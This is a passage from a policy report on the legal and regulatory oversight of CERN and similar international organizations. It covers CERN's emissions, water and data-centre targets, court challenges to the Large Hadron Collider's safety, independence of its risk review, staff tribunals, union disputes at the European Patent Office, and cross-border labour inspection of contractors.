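The target is CERN's own, so no outside authority could penalise CERN merely for missing it. A regulator would have to point to a law that CERN had broken, such as a rule on checking equipment for leaks. CERN might answer that its own policy on fluorinated gases, adopted in 2024, now applies instead of national rules. Guida described that policy as in line with EU regulation, but CERN does not report that any outside body has found it equivalent, a finding that CERN's radiation rules need. The host states could raise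 the matter in the tripartite committee or in the CERN Council. The Council could press the Director-General to act, which is probably the most effective remedy.

CERN has done much better on water. In 2024 it used 21 per cent less water than its ceiling allowed and 17 per cent less than in 2018. It treats and reuses water from some of its cooling towers and has improved the plants that purify water for its cooling circuits. But the specific savings CERN reports from these two measures total only about 26 megalitres a year, while its total use fell by 582 megalitres, so most of the reduction must have other causes.

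The water target was also much less demanding than the emissions target, which required a large cut. It allowed CERN to use 5 per cent more water than in 2018, and even the 2030 ceiling would allow 24 per cent more than CERN used in 2024. CERN can fairly reply that it is adding cooling towers for more powerful equipment, but meeting such a loose target does not show that self-set targets are effective.

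### CERN's data centre

CERN opened a new data centre at Prévessin, on the French side of its site, in February 2024. CERN designed it to supply up to 12 megawatts to its computers, in three phases, and plans to reach 8 megawatts in 2027 or 2028. The usual measure of a data centre's efficiency is its power usage effectiveness, the total power it draws divided by the power that reaches the computers. CERN's target is about 1.1, which means cooling and other overheads would add about a tenth to the power the computers use. CERN gives 1.5 as typical of large data centres and 1.2 to 1.4 for new ones.

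At full capacity and a power usage effectiveness of 1.1, the data centre would use about 116 gigawatt-hours a year, or 9 per cent of CERN's electricity consumption in 2024. CERN plans to connect a heat-recovery system in the winter of 2026–27 to help heat all the buildings at Prévessin.

According to CERN, French law applies to the data centre wherever CERN has no specific rule. CERN also says that it submits a noise assessment to the local authorities whenever it applies for a building permit for a significant new project, so the data centre should have needed both a permit and an assessment. CERN presents the efficiency figure and the heat recovery as its own objectives, not as conditions that France imposed.

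AFNOR, the French standards body, audits CERN's energy management every year under ISO 50001, an international standard. CERN has been certified since 2023 and renewed its certificate in 2026. The standard requires an organization to manage and improve its energy performance, but does not cap its electricity use. CERN chose to seek certification, so the penalty for failing an audit would be losing the certificate.

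A treaty-created developer would probably need a much larger data centre than CERN's to train advanced AI. CERN as a whole drew an average of about 147 megawatts in 2024, and a training site could plausibly need as much. At that scale, it would need a grid connection and planning permission, which would give the host state considerable influence before the site opened. Afterwards, under an arrangement like CERN's, the state would have to rely mostly on cooperation unless it had attached lasting conditions on power, water and noise to its approval.

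The developer's targets would also have to cover different emissions. CERN's ceiling applies to its direct emissions, which come mainly from detector gases. Most of a data centre's operating emissions would come from generating the electricity it buys. CERN's purchased electricity caused only 66,965 tonnes of emissions in 2024, or about 52 grams per kilowatt-hour, because it came mostly from France's low-carbon grid. A data centre in a country that burned mostly coal or gas would cause several times as many emissions per kilowatt-hour, and a ceiling on direct emissions would cover almost none of them.

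## Court challenges to the safety of CERN's collider

In 2008, as CERN prepared to start the Large Hadron Collider, some people feared that colliding protons might create microscopic black holes, which could settle inside the Earth and gradually consume it. CERN's environmental and radiation rules did not address this kind of harm. Opponents went to courts in Switzerland, the United States and Germany, and to the European Court of Human Rights. None of these courts stopped the collider or tried to resolve the physics dispute for itself.

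Swiss courts dismissed an action brought against CERN in Zurich in June 2008 because CERN's treaty with Switzerland gives it immunity, according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law review article by the American law professor Eric Johnson. Johnson found no sign that any opponent had asked CERN for arbitration instead. He thought it might be pointless to ask, since CERN controls the form the arbitration takes.

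### The lawsuit in Hawaii

In March 2008, Luis Sancho and Walter Wagner, both of Hawaii, sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, Fermilab and CERN. Besides black holes, they feared "strangelets", a hypothetical form of matter that might turn the Earth into more strangelets, and magnetic monopoles, hypothetical particles with only one magnetic pole.

The plaintiffs in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (2008) relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires US agencies to prepare an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment. The US District Court for the District of Hawaii considered how much the United States had paid towards the collider and how much control it had over the project. The United States had contributed $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, or about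 9 per cent, and courts had found in an earlier case that 10 per cent was too little. It was an observer on the CERN Council and had no vote. The court therefore concluded that the collider was not a major federal action and dismissed the case for lack of jurisdiction.

Judge Helen Gillmor accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate concerned "more than just the physicists", but held that it belonged in the political process. Her reading of the statute was fair, although American politicians had no vote at CERN.

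Wagner appealed. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on a different ground. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake a claimant needs to bring a case, because he had shown only a speculative fear, not a credible threat. The court also reasoned that the US government had not caused the alleged danger and that an order against it would not have affected the collider.

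The American courts never decided whether CERN was immune. CERN had objected, in a letter sent through the Swiss embassy, to how the plaintiffs had delivered their complaint, and the appeal court found that they had never properly served CERN. Johnson argued in 2009 that CERN had no immunity in American courts, and that its computing work with Fermilab gave courts in Illinois jurisdiction over it. A better-prepared claimant might have got further, but would still have had to get an American order enforced in France or Switzerland, where CERN had immunity.

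### Germany's duty to protect life

A German woman living in Zurich sued Germany instead of CERN. She wanted the government to use its position in the CERN Council to limit the collider to energies that older machines had reached. She relied on the right to life and physical integrity in the German constitution, which obliges the state to protect people from harm by others.

After lower courts refused her an urgent order, she went to the Federal Constitutional Court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), which set a standard for the state. The greater the possible harm, the less likely it has to be before the state must act, and scientists must have practically ruled out harm on an apocalyptic scale. If experts are discussing a comprehensible way such harm could happen, or cannot fully rule one out, the state must take precautions and stop any participation of its own in the project.

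The complaint was still inadmissible because she had not explained coherently how the disaster would happen, which she had to do however great the feared harm. Some of her supporting ideas were unpublished and had not been worked out even in outline. She also argued that the state had to disprove the warnings by experiment, but the court replied that demanding disproof does not substantiate a warning. Otherwise, anyone could stop any research project by inventing a catastrophe.

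The judges left the choice between the scientific theories to the government and asked only whether it had considered the tenable scientific views. An administrative court in Münster later rejected her claim too, finding no objective reason to doubt the safety reports, according to Vice's *CERN Is Not Creating World-Destroying Black Holes, Court Rules*.

Suing a member state avoids the organization's immunity but may not achieve much. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court left open whether the country's duty to protect life covers dangers from an international organization to which it belongs. Even if it does, a successful suit might only have obliged Germany to propose a lower collision energy to CERN's Council, where it had one of twenty votes.

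### The application to Strasbourg

Critics from Switzerland, Germany and Austria complained to the European Court of Human Rights in August 2008 that the collider violated the right to life. Science 2.0's *Stop CERN Euro Court Action Slips and Slides Forward* describes the case as one against CERN and its twenty member states, while Johnson cites it as one against Austria. CERN is not a party to the European Convention on Human Rights, so only states could have been liable under it.

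Three days later, the court refused to order a halt while it considered the complaint, and gave no reasons. Most such requests fail. The court received about 3,200 in 2008 and granted almost 750, mostly in immigration and asylum cases, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Annual Report 2008*. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of what the judges thought about the danger. Swissinfo's *Court rejects protest against Big Bang machine* reported that the complaint itself was still pending. Vice later wrote that the court had rejected a request for a hearing, but did not make clear whether this ended the case.

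### How CERN judged the risk

CERN's own assessments mattered because others relied on them. In Hawaii, for example, the US agencies cited CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) to support their claim that the collider was safe.

A group that CERN presented as independent wrote its earlier safety study, published in 2003. The study relied on Hawking radiation, the process by which physicists expect small black holes to evaporate almost at once. William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, then questioned how physicists had derived it, though he still thought the effect was almost certainly real. In 2007 CERN set up a new LHC Safety Assessment Group. According to Johnson, all five members were physicists from CERN's theory division. One of them, Michelangelo Mangano, also wrote the main paper the group relied on, with Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara.

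The new group's main argument was based on cosmic rays, fast particles from space that have always struck the Earth and other bodies, often with more energy than the collider can produce. *Comparison of cosmic ray flux at sqrt(s) > 14 TeV with LHC luminosity* (2008) estimated that about 6 × 10²² such collisions had occurred on Earth over four billion years, against 10¹⁷ in ten years at the collider. The equivalent of about 600,000 ten-year runs of the collider had therefore already taken place on Earth, and about seven billion on the Sun. These figures assume that the cosmic rays are single protons. The safety group noted that if they were heavier nuclei, the count would fall by a factor roughly equal to the number of protons and neutrons in each. For iron, which has 56, the Earth's total would still be more than 10,000 times the collider's.

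This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth. The collider's beams meet head-on, so a black hole made there might be slow enough to stay. Giddings and Mangano therefore calculated how fast a trapped black hole would grow, which depended on how many dimensions space and time have. With seven dimensions, it would take at least six billion years to threaten the Earth, but with five it might take only 300,000 years.

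Giddings and Mangano then looked for stars dense enough to stop even a fast black hole. Neutron stars are dense enough, but their magnetic fields might slow the incoming cosmic rays too much. Some white dwarfs, the dense remains of ordinary stars, have weaker fields, and the physicists found eight with a suitable mass, magnetic field and age. If cosmic rays could make dangerous black holes, the black holes should already have destroyed those stars. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

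CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, which CERN describes as a panel of independent scientists who advise its Council, reviewed and supported the work. Johnson noticed that the conclusions grew stronger at each stage. The safety group found "no conceivable danger". The committee then called the group's work "proof" and said that it excluded any possibility of danger, a stronger claim than Giddings and Mangano had made.

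The UK Institute of Physics and the executive committee of the American Physical Society's particle physics division also endorsed the safety group's report. In Germany, the federal parliament's research service (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages) prepared its own paper for members, *LHC Projekt*, on fears about the collider's safety. However, most of the scientific reviewers were particle physicists, whose field stood to gain from the collider.

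### The critics and the physicists' replies

Otto Rössler, a German chaos theorist, calculated that black holes from the collider might end the world in just over five years. Hermann Nicolai, a gravitational physicist at a Max Planck institute, found Rössler's argument invalid and internally inconsistent. Germany's committee for particle physics, the Komitee für Elementarteilchenphysik, also responded in a public statement, *Der LHC ist sicher* (2008).

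The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga raised two more careful objections to the work of Giddings and Mangano. He used a different model of black holes to argue that they might destroy the Earth while leaving white dwarfs intact. He also argued that black holes smaller than Giddings and Mangano had assumed might pass through a white dwarf. He asked CERN to raise the collider's energy gradually.

Giddings and Mangano answered within three weeks that Plaga had used a formula inconsistently and that the basis of his scenario seemed implausible. Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms, who had developed the model Plaga used, then wrote a paper with Sergio Fabi arguing that there was no danger. That is strong evidence against Plaga's first objection. Johnson had found no reply to the second by late 2009.

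John Ellis, a member of the safety group, told colleagues that the best answer was to get the collider working. This was a poor argument, because Giddings and Mangano had considered black holes that would grow unnoticed for hundreds of thousands of years. Years of safe operation do, however, count against Rössler's forecast. CERN started the collider at half its design energy, roughly as Plaga had wanted, but it did so because an electrical fault had damaged the machine in 2008.

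The physicists had much the stronger scientific argument. For a disaster to happen, the collider would have to be able to make black holes, which probably requires extra dimensions. The black holes would then have to survive instead of evaporating, and grow quickly inside the Earth even though similar ones had not destroyed white dwarfs. CERN was right about the physics, but its review was not independent.

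### Judging the institution instead of the physics

Johnson accepted that a judge could not check the calculations. Choosing between expert witnesses would not help much either, because both sides had a personal stake. Nearly everyone qualified to testify had a career in the field, and critics feared that the collider would kill them.

Johnson also did not think a court could simply weigh costs against benefits. Richard Posner, an American judge, had tried this for an earlier collider on Long Island. He assumed a one-in-a-million chance of human extinction over ten years and valued that loss at $500 trillion after discounting, which gave the project a net cost of $100 million. When Johnson assumed somewhat larger research benefits and a somewhat lower value for a life, the result was a net gain of $1.1 billion.

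Johnson proposed that courts examine how likely the scientists were to be mistaken. A judge would ask whether the underlying theory was new or unstable, whether the work might contain errors, and whether groupthink or self-interest had influenced the scientists or led them to neglect a danger. He pointed to the *Challenger* and *Columbia* space shuttle disasters, in which highly trained people had missed fatal problems. He also noted that new theory had undermined two of CERN's earlier safety arguments within five years. He took no position on whether a court should stop the collider, but thought the question deserved a proper hearing.

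His method is more useful for deciding how far to trust an assurance of safety than for deciding whether a danger exists, because CERN's physicists would have had the same careers at stake whether or not the collider was dangerous. It also depends on internal documents and testimony, which courts in CERN's host states could not compel it to provide. The Bundesverfassungsgericht would probably have required more than this method provides, since it held that general distrust of physics does not make a warning coherent.

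### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, made a related point using probability. A safety report estimates the chance of a catastrophe on the assumption that its own argument is sound. The overall chance also depends on what happens if the argument is flawed:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the chance that the argument is flawed.

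Mistakes of this kind are not rare. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Many errors never lead to a retraction, though physics may be more reliable than medicine. Ord and colleagues suggested assessing separately whether the theory is adequate, the model applies it properly and the calculations are correct.

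Physicists have not published odds for a black-hole disaster, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ at a conference in Oxford. Even if his calculation supports that number, the chance that the argument contains an error must be far greater.

That does not make the collider dangerous, because a harmless machine stays harmless even if a paper about its safety contains a mistake. The hardest number to estimate is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. If that chance were one in a trillion instead of one in a thousand, a one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw would add only one in 10¹⁵ to the overall risk. The formula shows why this number matters, but the number has to be estimated separately.

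The physicists' best reply is that they had more than one argument. Ord and colleagues agreed that independent arguments reduce the problem. If two arguments each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and their flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. The arguments from black-hole evaporation and from the survival of white dwarfs rest on largely different evidence, although members of the same scientific community checked both.

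Another objection, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, is that if tiny probabilities count, a large enough imagined disaster could block almost anything. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) answers it partly by considering who is raising the concern, and the German court's demand for a coherent account has a similar effect. The paper adds that the objection has little force for advanced AI, because the claimed probabilities of disaster are far from tiny.

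### Why radiation is easier to supervise

France and Switzerland can measure CERN's radiation and compare it with a legal limit, but they can't measure the probability of a dangerous black hole, and no treaty with CERN sets an acceptable probability. The host states could ask CERN to suspend operations to protect their own security, but they had no agreed test for when to do so.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court drew a similar contrast between the collider case and its earlier nuclear power cases. Everyone in the nuclear cases agreed that radioactivity could kill, but they disputed whether technology could control it. In the collider case, the parties disagreed about whether there was any danger.

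When there is no limit to check, it matters a great deal who carries out the assessment. CERN's own physicists assessed the collider's safety and its own advisory committee reviewed their work, while outside bodies mostly commented on the result. CERN's member states could have asked the Council to appoint a panel with no CERN staff and with experts from outside particle physics. They could have given the panel access to internal documents and asked it to report before the collider started. This would not have required a court or a waiver of immunity.

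## Employment law, contractors and labour inspection

A technician on CERN's staff and an electrician from an outside firm may work in the same tunnel under different employment law. CERN's own rules govern the technician's pay, hours and dismissal, and an international tribunal hears any dispute. The electrician has an ordinary employer, so French or Swiss labour law applies, she can go to the local courts, and labour inspectors can check on the firm.

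Many people on such a site belong to neither group. At the end of 2011, CERN paid about 3,500 people and hosted more than 10,000 visiting scientists paid by institutions in their home countries, according to a report to the French National Assembly (Bataille 2013, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*). The visitors follow CERN's safety rules on the site, but their employment disputes are with the universities and institutes that pay them.

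### Staff regulations and administrative tribunals

An international organization employs its staff under staff regulations, which its governing body adopts. They cover most of what a national employment code would, including appointment, working hours, leave, discipline and dismissal. The host state can't change these terms by amending its labour law.

A technician dismissed by CERN for poor work first appeals inside the organization, where a joint board advises the Director-General, who makes the final decision. If she loses, she has 90 days to complain to the Administrative Tribunal of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. The tribunal sits in Geneva and serves the staff of about sixty organizations, including CERN, the ITER Organization and the European Patent Organisation. The UN has had its own two-level system of tribunals since 2009.

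The ILO tribunal decides whether the organization followed its own rules, the terms of the appointment and general principles of law, such as the right to be heard before a dismissal. It does not normally apply French or Swiss dismissal law. It can cancel the decision, order the organization to take the technician back or award her compensation, and its judgments are final.

This is a court with independent judges, and it regularly rules against organizations. But it rarely holds oral hearings, and a technician who loses there cannot appeal to a higher court, whereas the electrician in the same tunnel could appeal against a French or Swiss judgment.

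### The test in Waite and Kennedy

The leading case on whether this is enough is the European Court of Human Rights' *Waite and Kennedy v. Germany* (1999). Richard Waite and Terry Kennedy were programmers at the European Space Agency's operations centre in Darmstadt. Outside companies employed them and hired them out to the agency for more than a decade. When the arrangement ended, they sued the agency in the German labour courts, relying on a German law on temporary workers that in some circumstances makes the business using a worker the employer.

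The German courts held that the agency was immune, so Waite and Kennedy complained that Germany had denied them access to a court, which Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees. The Strasbourg judges accepted that immunity limited this right and that it served the legitimate aim of letting international organizations work without interference from individual governments. The judges then had to decide whether the limit was proportionate. A material factor was whether the two men had "reasonable alternative means" of protecting their rights.

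The judges found that the men had reasonable alternatives to suing the agency in national courts. The agency's treaty provided ways of settling private disputes, including an independent appeals board for staff, and the men could also have sought redress from the companies that had hired them out. The judges added that the proportionality test must not force an organization to litigate in national courts over employment conditions set by national labour law. They unanimously found no violation.

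The alternatives were weaker than this suggests. Waite and Kennedy wanted permanent jobs at the agency, which the companies that supplied them could not provide. The appeals board heard disputes with staff members, and the two men wanted a court to decide whether they had become staff members.

The European Commission of Human Rights, which then examined cases before the Court did, had divided by seventeen votes to fifteen. In a dissenting opinion reproduced by Lexploria, the dissenter accepted that it was debatable whether the German law could bind an organization with its own staff regulations, but thought that a court should decide that question despite the organization's immunity. That seems logically right, but the majority's answer is more practical, since an organization that had to argue the point before a labour court in every host state would lose much of the benefit of immunity.

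### How courts have used the test

The test matters most when an organization gives its staff no way to have a dispute heard. The African Development Bank dismissed an employee in 1995, when it had no staff tribunal. In 2005 France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation, refused to let the bank rely on its immunity, because the employee would otherwise have had no access to a judge.

Belgian courts have gone further and examined the quality of the alternative to going to court. A former employee of the Western European Union, a defence organization, had access to an internal appeals commission. A Brussels labour court still rejected the organization's immunity in 2003, partly because the commission did not sit in public and the organization's council appointed its members for short terms. Belgium's Court of Cassation upheld the ruling in 2009.

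The Strasbourg court has been more lenient. In *Klausecker v. Germany* (2015), a disabled man complained that the European Patent Office had refused to hire him after a medical examination. The ILO tribunal had declined to hear him because he had never been on the staff. The office then offered him arbitration, which the court considered a reasonable alternative.

An organization can sometimes keep its immunity even when claimants have no alternative forum. In 2013, the same court upheld the UN's immunity from a claim by relatives of people murdered at Srebrenica, although they could not bring that claim anywhere else. The case concerned a peacekeeping mission under the Security Council's powers, so it probably offers little help to an organization that neglects to set up a staff tribunal.

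Joining the ILO tribunal is a fairly simple way for a new organization to give its staff the means of redress that the International Law Commission's draft guidelines call for. Providing redress for job applicants, agency workers and unions is harder, because they may not count as staff.

### The European Patent Office and its unions

Two unions tested that last gap in the Netherlands. The European Patent Office has its headquarters in Munich and a large branch at Rijswijk, near The Hague. In 2013 it introduced rules that required staff to tell the president the grounds, scope, starting date and duration of a strike in advance, and allowed the president to limit how long it lasted. VEOB, the union at the Rijswijk branch, and SUEPO, the office-wide umbrella union, argued that the rules unduly restricted the right to strike. They also complained that the office hampered their work and excluded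 them from collective bargaining.

The unions asked the district court in The Hague for an urgent order. According to a legal commentary published by SUEPO, neither the ILO tribunal nor any other international body could hear a collective labour dispute between the organization and its unions, which would have left the unions with no alternative to the national courts. On 14 January 2014 the district court rejected the organization's claim to immunity.

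The appeal court in The Hague did the same in 2015 and ordered the organization to give the unions unrestricted access to its email system, stop applying the strike rules and admit the unions to collective bargaining. The Dutch government objected that the judgment conflicted with the Netherlands' treaty obligations, and the justice minister told bailiffs not to enforce it. The state then joined the organization's appeal.

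On 20 January 2017 the Supreme Court of the Netherlands reversed both rulings and held that Dutch courts had no jurisdiction (*Dutch courts have no jurisdiction in European Patent Organisation dispute*, 2017). It applied the Strasbourg test but asked whether the unions' rights were sufficiently protected even if the unions could not bring a claim themselves. The court concluded that the essence of the right of access to a court was intact because individual employees and staff representatives could use the internal procedure and then go to the ILO tribunal.

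This reasoning works better for strikes than for bargaining. An employee who loses pay for striking can challenge the deduction and, with it, the rule behind it. But it is hard to see how an employee could claim individually that the office must negotiate with a union, because the right to negotiate belongs to the union. UCALL Blog's *Dutch Supreme Court upholds immunity of the European Patent Organization* (2017) noted that the case had drawn wide attention to poor employment conditions at the office, which the ruling left for others to address. SUEPO then complained to the European Court of Human Rights, as World IP Review's *EPO immune from Dutch jurisdiction in trade union row, says Supreme Court* reported in May 2017.

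In July 2022 the ILO tribunal upheld individual complaints against the office's 2013 circular on strikes and set it aside because it violated the right to strike. This supports the Supreme Court's view that the tribunal could deal with the substance of the unions' complaint. But the ruling came nine years after the office introduced the rules and seven years after the Dutch appeal court ordered it to stop applying them. The right to strike is much less useful to staff if they must wait that long to find out whether they may use it.

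### Local staff in Chile

The European Southern Observatory (ESO), an international organization based near Munich, runs large telescopes in northern Chile. Its 1963 agreement with Chile gave it broad immunity, and it employed its Chilean staff under its own rules, not Chile's labour code. In the early 1990s, while ESO was preparing to build its Very Large Telescope on Cerro Paranal, Chilean workers and politicians objected that Chileans working for ESO in their own country lacked rights that other workers there had.

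Chile and ESO settled the matter in a supplementary agreement, signed in April 1995 and in force from the end of 1996. ESO kept its immunity but agreed to bring its rules for local staff into line with basic principles of Chilean labour law, including freedom of association and collective bargaining. The agreement also guaranteed Chilean astronomers up to 10 per cent of the observing time.

The settlement gave local staff collective representation without putting ESO under the Chilean labour courts, which is more than the Dutch unions achieved by suing. Chile had leverage because ESO needed its co-operation on a new and expensive telescope. In the European Patent Organisation dispute, the Netherlands instead defended the organization's immunity against unions on Dutch territory. Staff who want better terms may therefore depend on whether the host government is willing to confront the organization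 over their complaint.

It also makes sense to distinguish local staff. An astronomer who moves from Munich to Chile for a few years benefits from a uniform international contract. A Chilean mechanic who has always lived nearby compares the job with others in the region and may see little benefit in rules that differ from those of every other local employer.

### Contractors at CERN: the 1999 arrangement

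An outside firm does not share the organization's immunity, so the host state can protect the firm's workers much more easily. The difficulty is getting two sets of rules and two sets of inspectors to work on one site. In October 1999 CERN issued a document setting out such arrangements for occupational safety, replacing one from 1988. The labour authorities of Geneva and of the neighbouring French department of Ain approved it in exchanges of letters.

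Under the arrangement in CERN (1999), a contractor must obey the safety rules of the host state where it is working and CERN's own safety rules, which apply everywhere on the site. Its subcontractors have the same duties. The host states' inspectors check compliance with national rules, while CERN's safety commission checks compliance with CERN's rules and helps the inspectors with theirs. These checks do not relieve the contractor of liability, and CERN accepts no liability for an accident that a contractor causes by ignoring the rules.

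The arrangement does not expressly specify which rule prevails in a conflict, but in most cases the contractor can satisfy both by following the stricter one. CERN's rules must generally provide at least as much safety as the host states' rules, and CERN must tell the authorities about any differences through a joint committee. Where CERN has no rule, or an incomplete one, the host state's rule applies. The labour authorities approved the arrangement's text, whereas a similar statement in CERN's environmental reports is only CERN's description of its own practice.

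CERN gave four reasons for writing its own safety rules. It wanted the same rules on both sides of the border, and it needed rules for activities that no national regulation covered and for those that took place only at CERN. It also wanted to stay neutral between firms from different member states bidding for contracts. A French bidder might otherwise have an advantage over a Spanish one because it already knew the rules.

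#### Inspectors on the site

The host states' labour inspectors have access to CERN's site and normally visit contractors on their own initiative, though they generally coordinate their visits with CERN and must take account of its status. They have considerably more freedom than the radiation authorities, who visit on dates that CERN has agreed to.

CERN (2025), the current guide for firms working on the site, confirms that both states' authorities are entitled to inspect those firms. It also allows the authorities and CERN's representatives to stop an activity immediately, and the firm gets no compensation for the lost time.

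These rules largely solve the problem of the tower crane with the fraying cable if a contractor owns the crane. The contractor must have its lifting equipment inspected before first use and periodically afterwards, as the applicable law requires, and must show CERN proof on request. An inspector who finds that nobody has tested the crane for three years can stop the work and take action against the contractor. The 1999 arrangement would not give her these powers if CERN owned the crane and operated it with its own staff.

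Agency workers fall between the two groups. The arrangement treats workers supplied directly to CERN by a temporary employment agency as CERN personnel when it comes to CERN's safety duties as the user of their labour. Their contract is still with the agency, so they would bring a claim for unpaid wages against the agency. The Strasbourg court suggested that Waite and Kennedy might have brought a claim of this kind.

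#### Thresholds for extra duties

The 1999 arrangement set more demanding requirements for larger jobs. Medium or large works fell into a first category if they took more than 500 man-days, involved several contractors and created a risk that the contractors' activities would interfere with one another. The joint committee kept a list of these worksites.

The committee had to set up an inter-firm body for health, safety and working conditions if a first-category job involved several contractors and exceeded 10,000 man-days, roughly 50 people working for 200 days. Both figures also appear in French rules on construction sites. They make sense because many serious accidents on large sites happen when one firm endangers another's workers, for example by lifting a load over people laying cables.

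CERN has since changed how it manages such work. New internal rules on works and services took effect on 1 June 2016, according to CERN's *Risks associated with works and services*. The 2025 guide no longer uses man-days to define the categories:

| Category in the 2025 guide | Required documents |
|---|---|
| First category: large-scale operations | CERN writes a coordination plan for work and safety, and each contractor and subcontractor writes its own safety plan |
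| Second category: other operations | CERN and the contractor write a prevention plan together |
| Technical stops, when machines are shut down for work | CERN writes a specific coordination plan, and each contractor and subcontractor assesses its risks |

The 1999 arrangement may still be in force, because CERN's *Statement relating to conditions governing the provision of services in France*, a web page for contractors, still lists it. Most likely, the basic division of responsibility between CERN and the inspectors remains, and newer internal rules now govern the practical details.

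### One labour law for each cross-border contract

The 1999 arrangement dealt with safety but left the harder problem of pay and hours unresolved. The Swiss Federal Council's *Convention entre le Conseil fédéral de la Confédération suisse et le Gouvernement* (1965), a treaty between France and Switzerland, applies Swiss law to the Swiss part of CERN's site and French law to the French part, subject to CERN's agreements with each state. This rule is hard to reconcile with the CERN safety officer's slide, in which national laws were described as inapplicable, although CERN is not a party to the treaty.

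The rule was a nuisance for a cleaning firm with buildings on both sides of the border. Bataille explained that French overtime began after 35 hours a week, while Swiss overtime began after the contractual hours or a limit of 45 or 50. French workers had five weeks' paid leave, one more than Swiss workers. France had a statutory minimum wage. Switzerland had no national one, though collective agreements set minimum pay in some industries and the canton of Geneva has had its own minimum wage since 2020. Two cleaners with the same employer could therefore have different terms if they worked on different sides of the border, and it was unclear which terms applied to a cleaner who crossed it several times a day.

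CERN raised the problem with its host states in 1994. They signed two agreements on 18 October 2010, after the European Commission had checked that the plan was compatible with EU law. One amended the 1965 treaty, and the other was a three-way agreement that gave CERN its role in the system. The agreements took effect on 15 and 18 January 2014.

For each service contract that covers both the French and Swiss parts of its site, CERN now works out in advance which country most of the work will take place in. It must use objective, measurable criteria, and may count workstations, jobs, installations, rooms or floor area. That country's labour law then applies to all the contractor's employees who work on the contract. If 60 per cent of the floor area to be cleaned is in France, French rules on hours, leave and minimum pay also cover a cleaner who works only in Swiss buildings. CERN announces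 the result in the call for tenders, so that all bidders can calculate their wage costs on the same basis.

The chosen law applies for the length of the contract, including extensions. If the balance of work between the two sides of the site shifts permanently, CERN would issue a new call for tenders, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. A subcontractor that works on both sides follows the main contractor's law, but one that works on only one side follows that side's law. Two people cleaning the same Swiss corridor could therefore be under different laws if one of them worked for a subcontractor that operated only on the Swiss side.

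Article 11 of the annex added to the 1965 treaty gave labour inspectors an unusual power to work across a national border. Inspectors from either state may visit any part of the site, following their own procedures, to check that contractors correctly apply the law of the inspectors' country. For example, a Geneva inspector could visit a workshop in France to check a contract under Swiss law, and the Swiss authorities would prosecute any offence. The article also restates that the site is under CERN's authority and control, so inspectors cannot simply ignore CERN.

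The agreements do not cover hiring, dismissal, staff representation or residence permits, which remain subject to the ordinary territorial rules. They do not cover social security contributions either. When Bataille presented the agreements in 2013, Jean-Luc Reitzer, another deputy, objected that dismissal and representation were exactly where problems could arise. He had in mind the airport at Basel-Mulhouse, which stands on French soil but has many Swiss employers, some of whom had left after a French court required them to apply French employment law.

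Geneva's unions would have preferred one special set of rules for everyone on CERN's site, but accepted that the agreements were an improvement. A single code would have been fairer to workers on different contracts, who may still do similar jobs for different pay, but it would have been much harder to negotiate. The list of matters in the agreements closely follows an EU directive on workers sent abroad by their employers, and France could not easily have gone beyond it without conflicting with EU law.

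### Labour inspection at ITER and the Patent Office

ITER has a single host state, so it does not need CERN's method of choosing a labour law for each contract. French inspectors also have a wider role at ITER than at CERN, because ITER must observe French rules on workers' health and safety and has agreed a protocol with France on labour inspection. French safety law, such as the rules on scaffolding, therefore protects ITER's own staff as well as its contractors' workers.

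But French law does not govern the rest of the engineer's employment. ITER's staff regulations govern whether it may dismiss her, and the ILO tribunal hears her complaint if it does. The members accepted French standards on physical danger without giving French courts control over the careers of international staff. This division is sensible because unsafe scaffolding can injure anyone nearby, while a dispute over promotion affects only the organization and its employee.

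The European Patent Organisation has a duty to cooperate over labour inspection at the Patent Office's branch in Rijswijk, but this does not entitle Dutch inspectors to turn up unannounced and interview staff about excessive hours or bullying. If the Office's president refused to admit the inspectors, the Dutch government would have to raise the matter with the organization or go to arbitration.

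The inspectorate has more options if the complaint concerns a Dutch cleaning firm working at Rijswijk. It can request the firm's payroll and interview its managers at the firm's own offices, without entering the European Patent Office. Checking whether the cleaners have safe equipment is harder because it may require a visit. The organization and the Netherlands could agree on a standing right of access like the one at CERN. It would be hard to argue that inspecting a cleaning firm threatens the independence of patent examiners.

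### Strikes and collective bargaining

Staff of international organizations are usually free to join a union, and the ILO tribunal recognises their freedom of association and right to strike. However, they often have no legal way to make the organization negotiate. Elected staff committees have a right to be consulted, but the governing body can generally adopt new pay or pension rules over their objections. In many countries, by contrast, a union can ask a labour court to order an employer to bargain or to respect a collective agreement.

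Organizations can reasonably reply that member states pay the salaries and decide the budget together, so a director-general cannot promise a pay rise that the members have not approved. Staff come from many countries with different bargaining traditions, and applying the host state's system would favour one of them. Organizations can also point out that their staff often have good pay and pensions, commonly free of national income tax, and access to an independent tribunal.

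These points justify leaving the final decision on pay with the members, but they do not justify refusing to talk to a union or letting an organization's president decide how long a strike against the president's own policies may last. ESO's promise to its Chilean staff suggests that an organization can accept collective bargaining without losing its independence.

### Protection for whistleblowers

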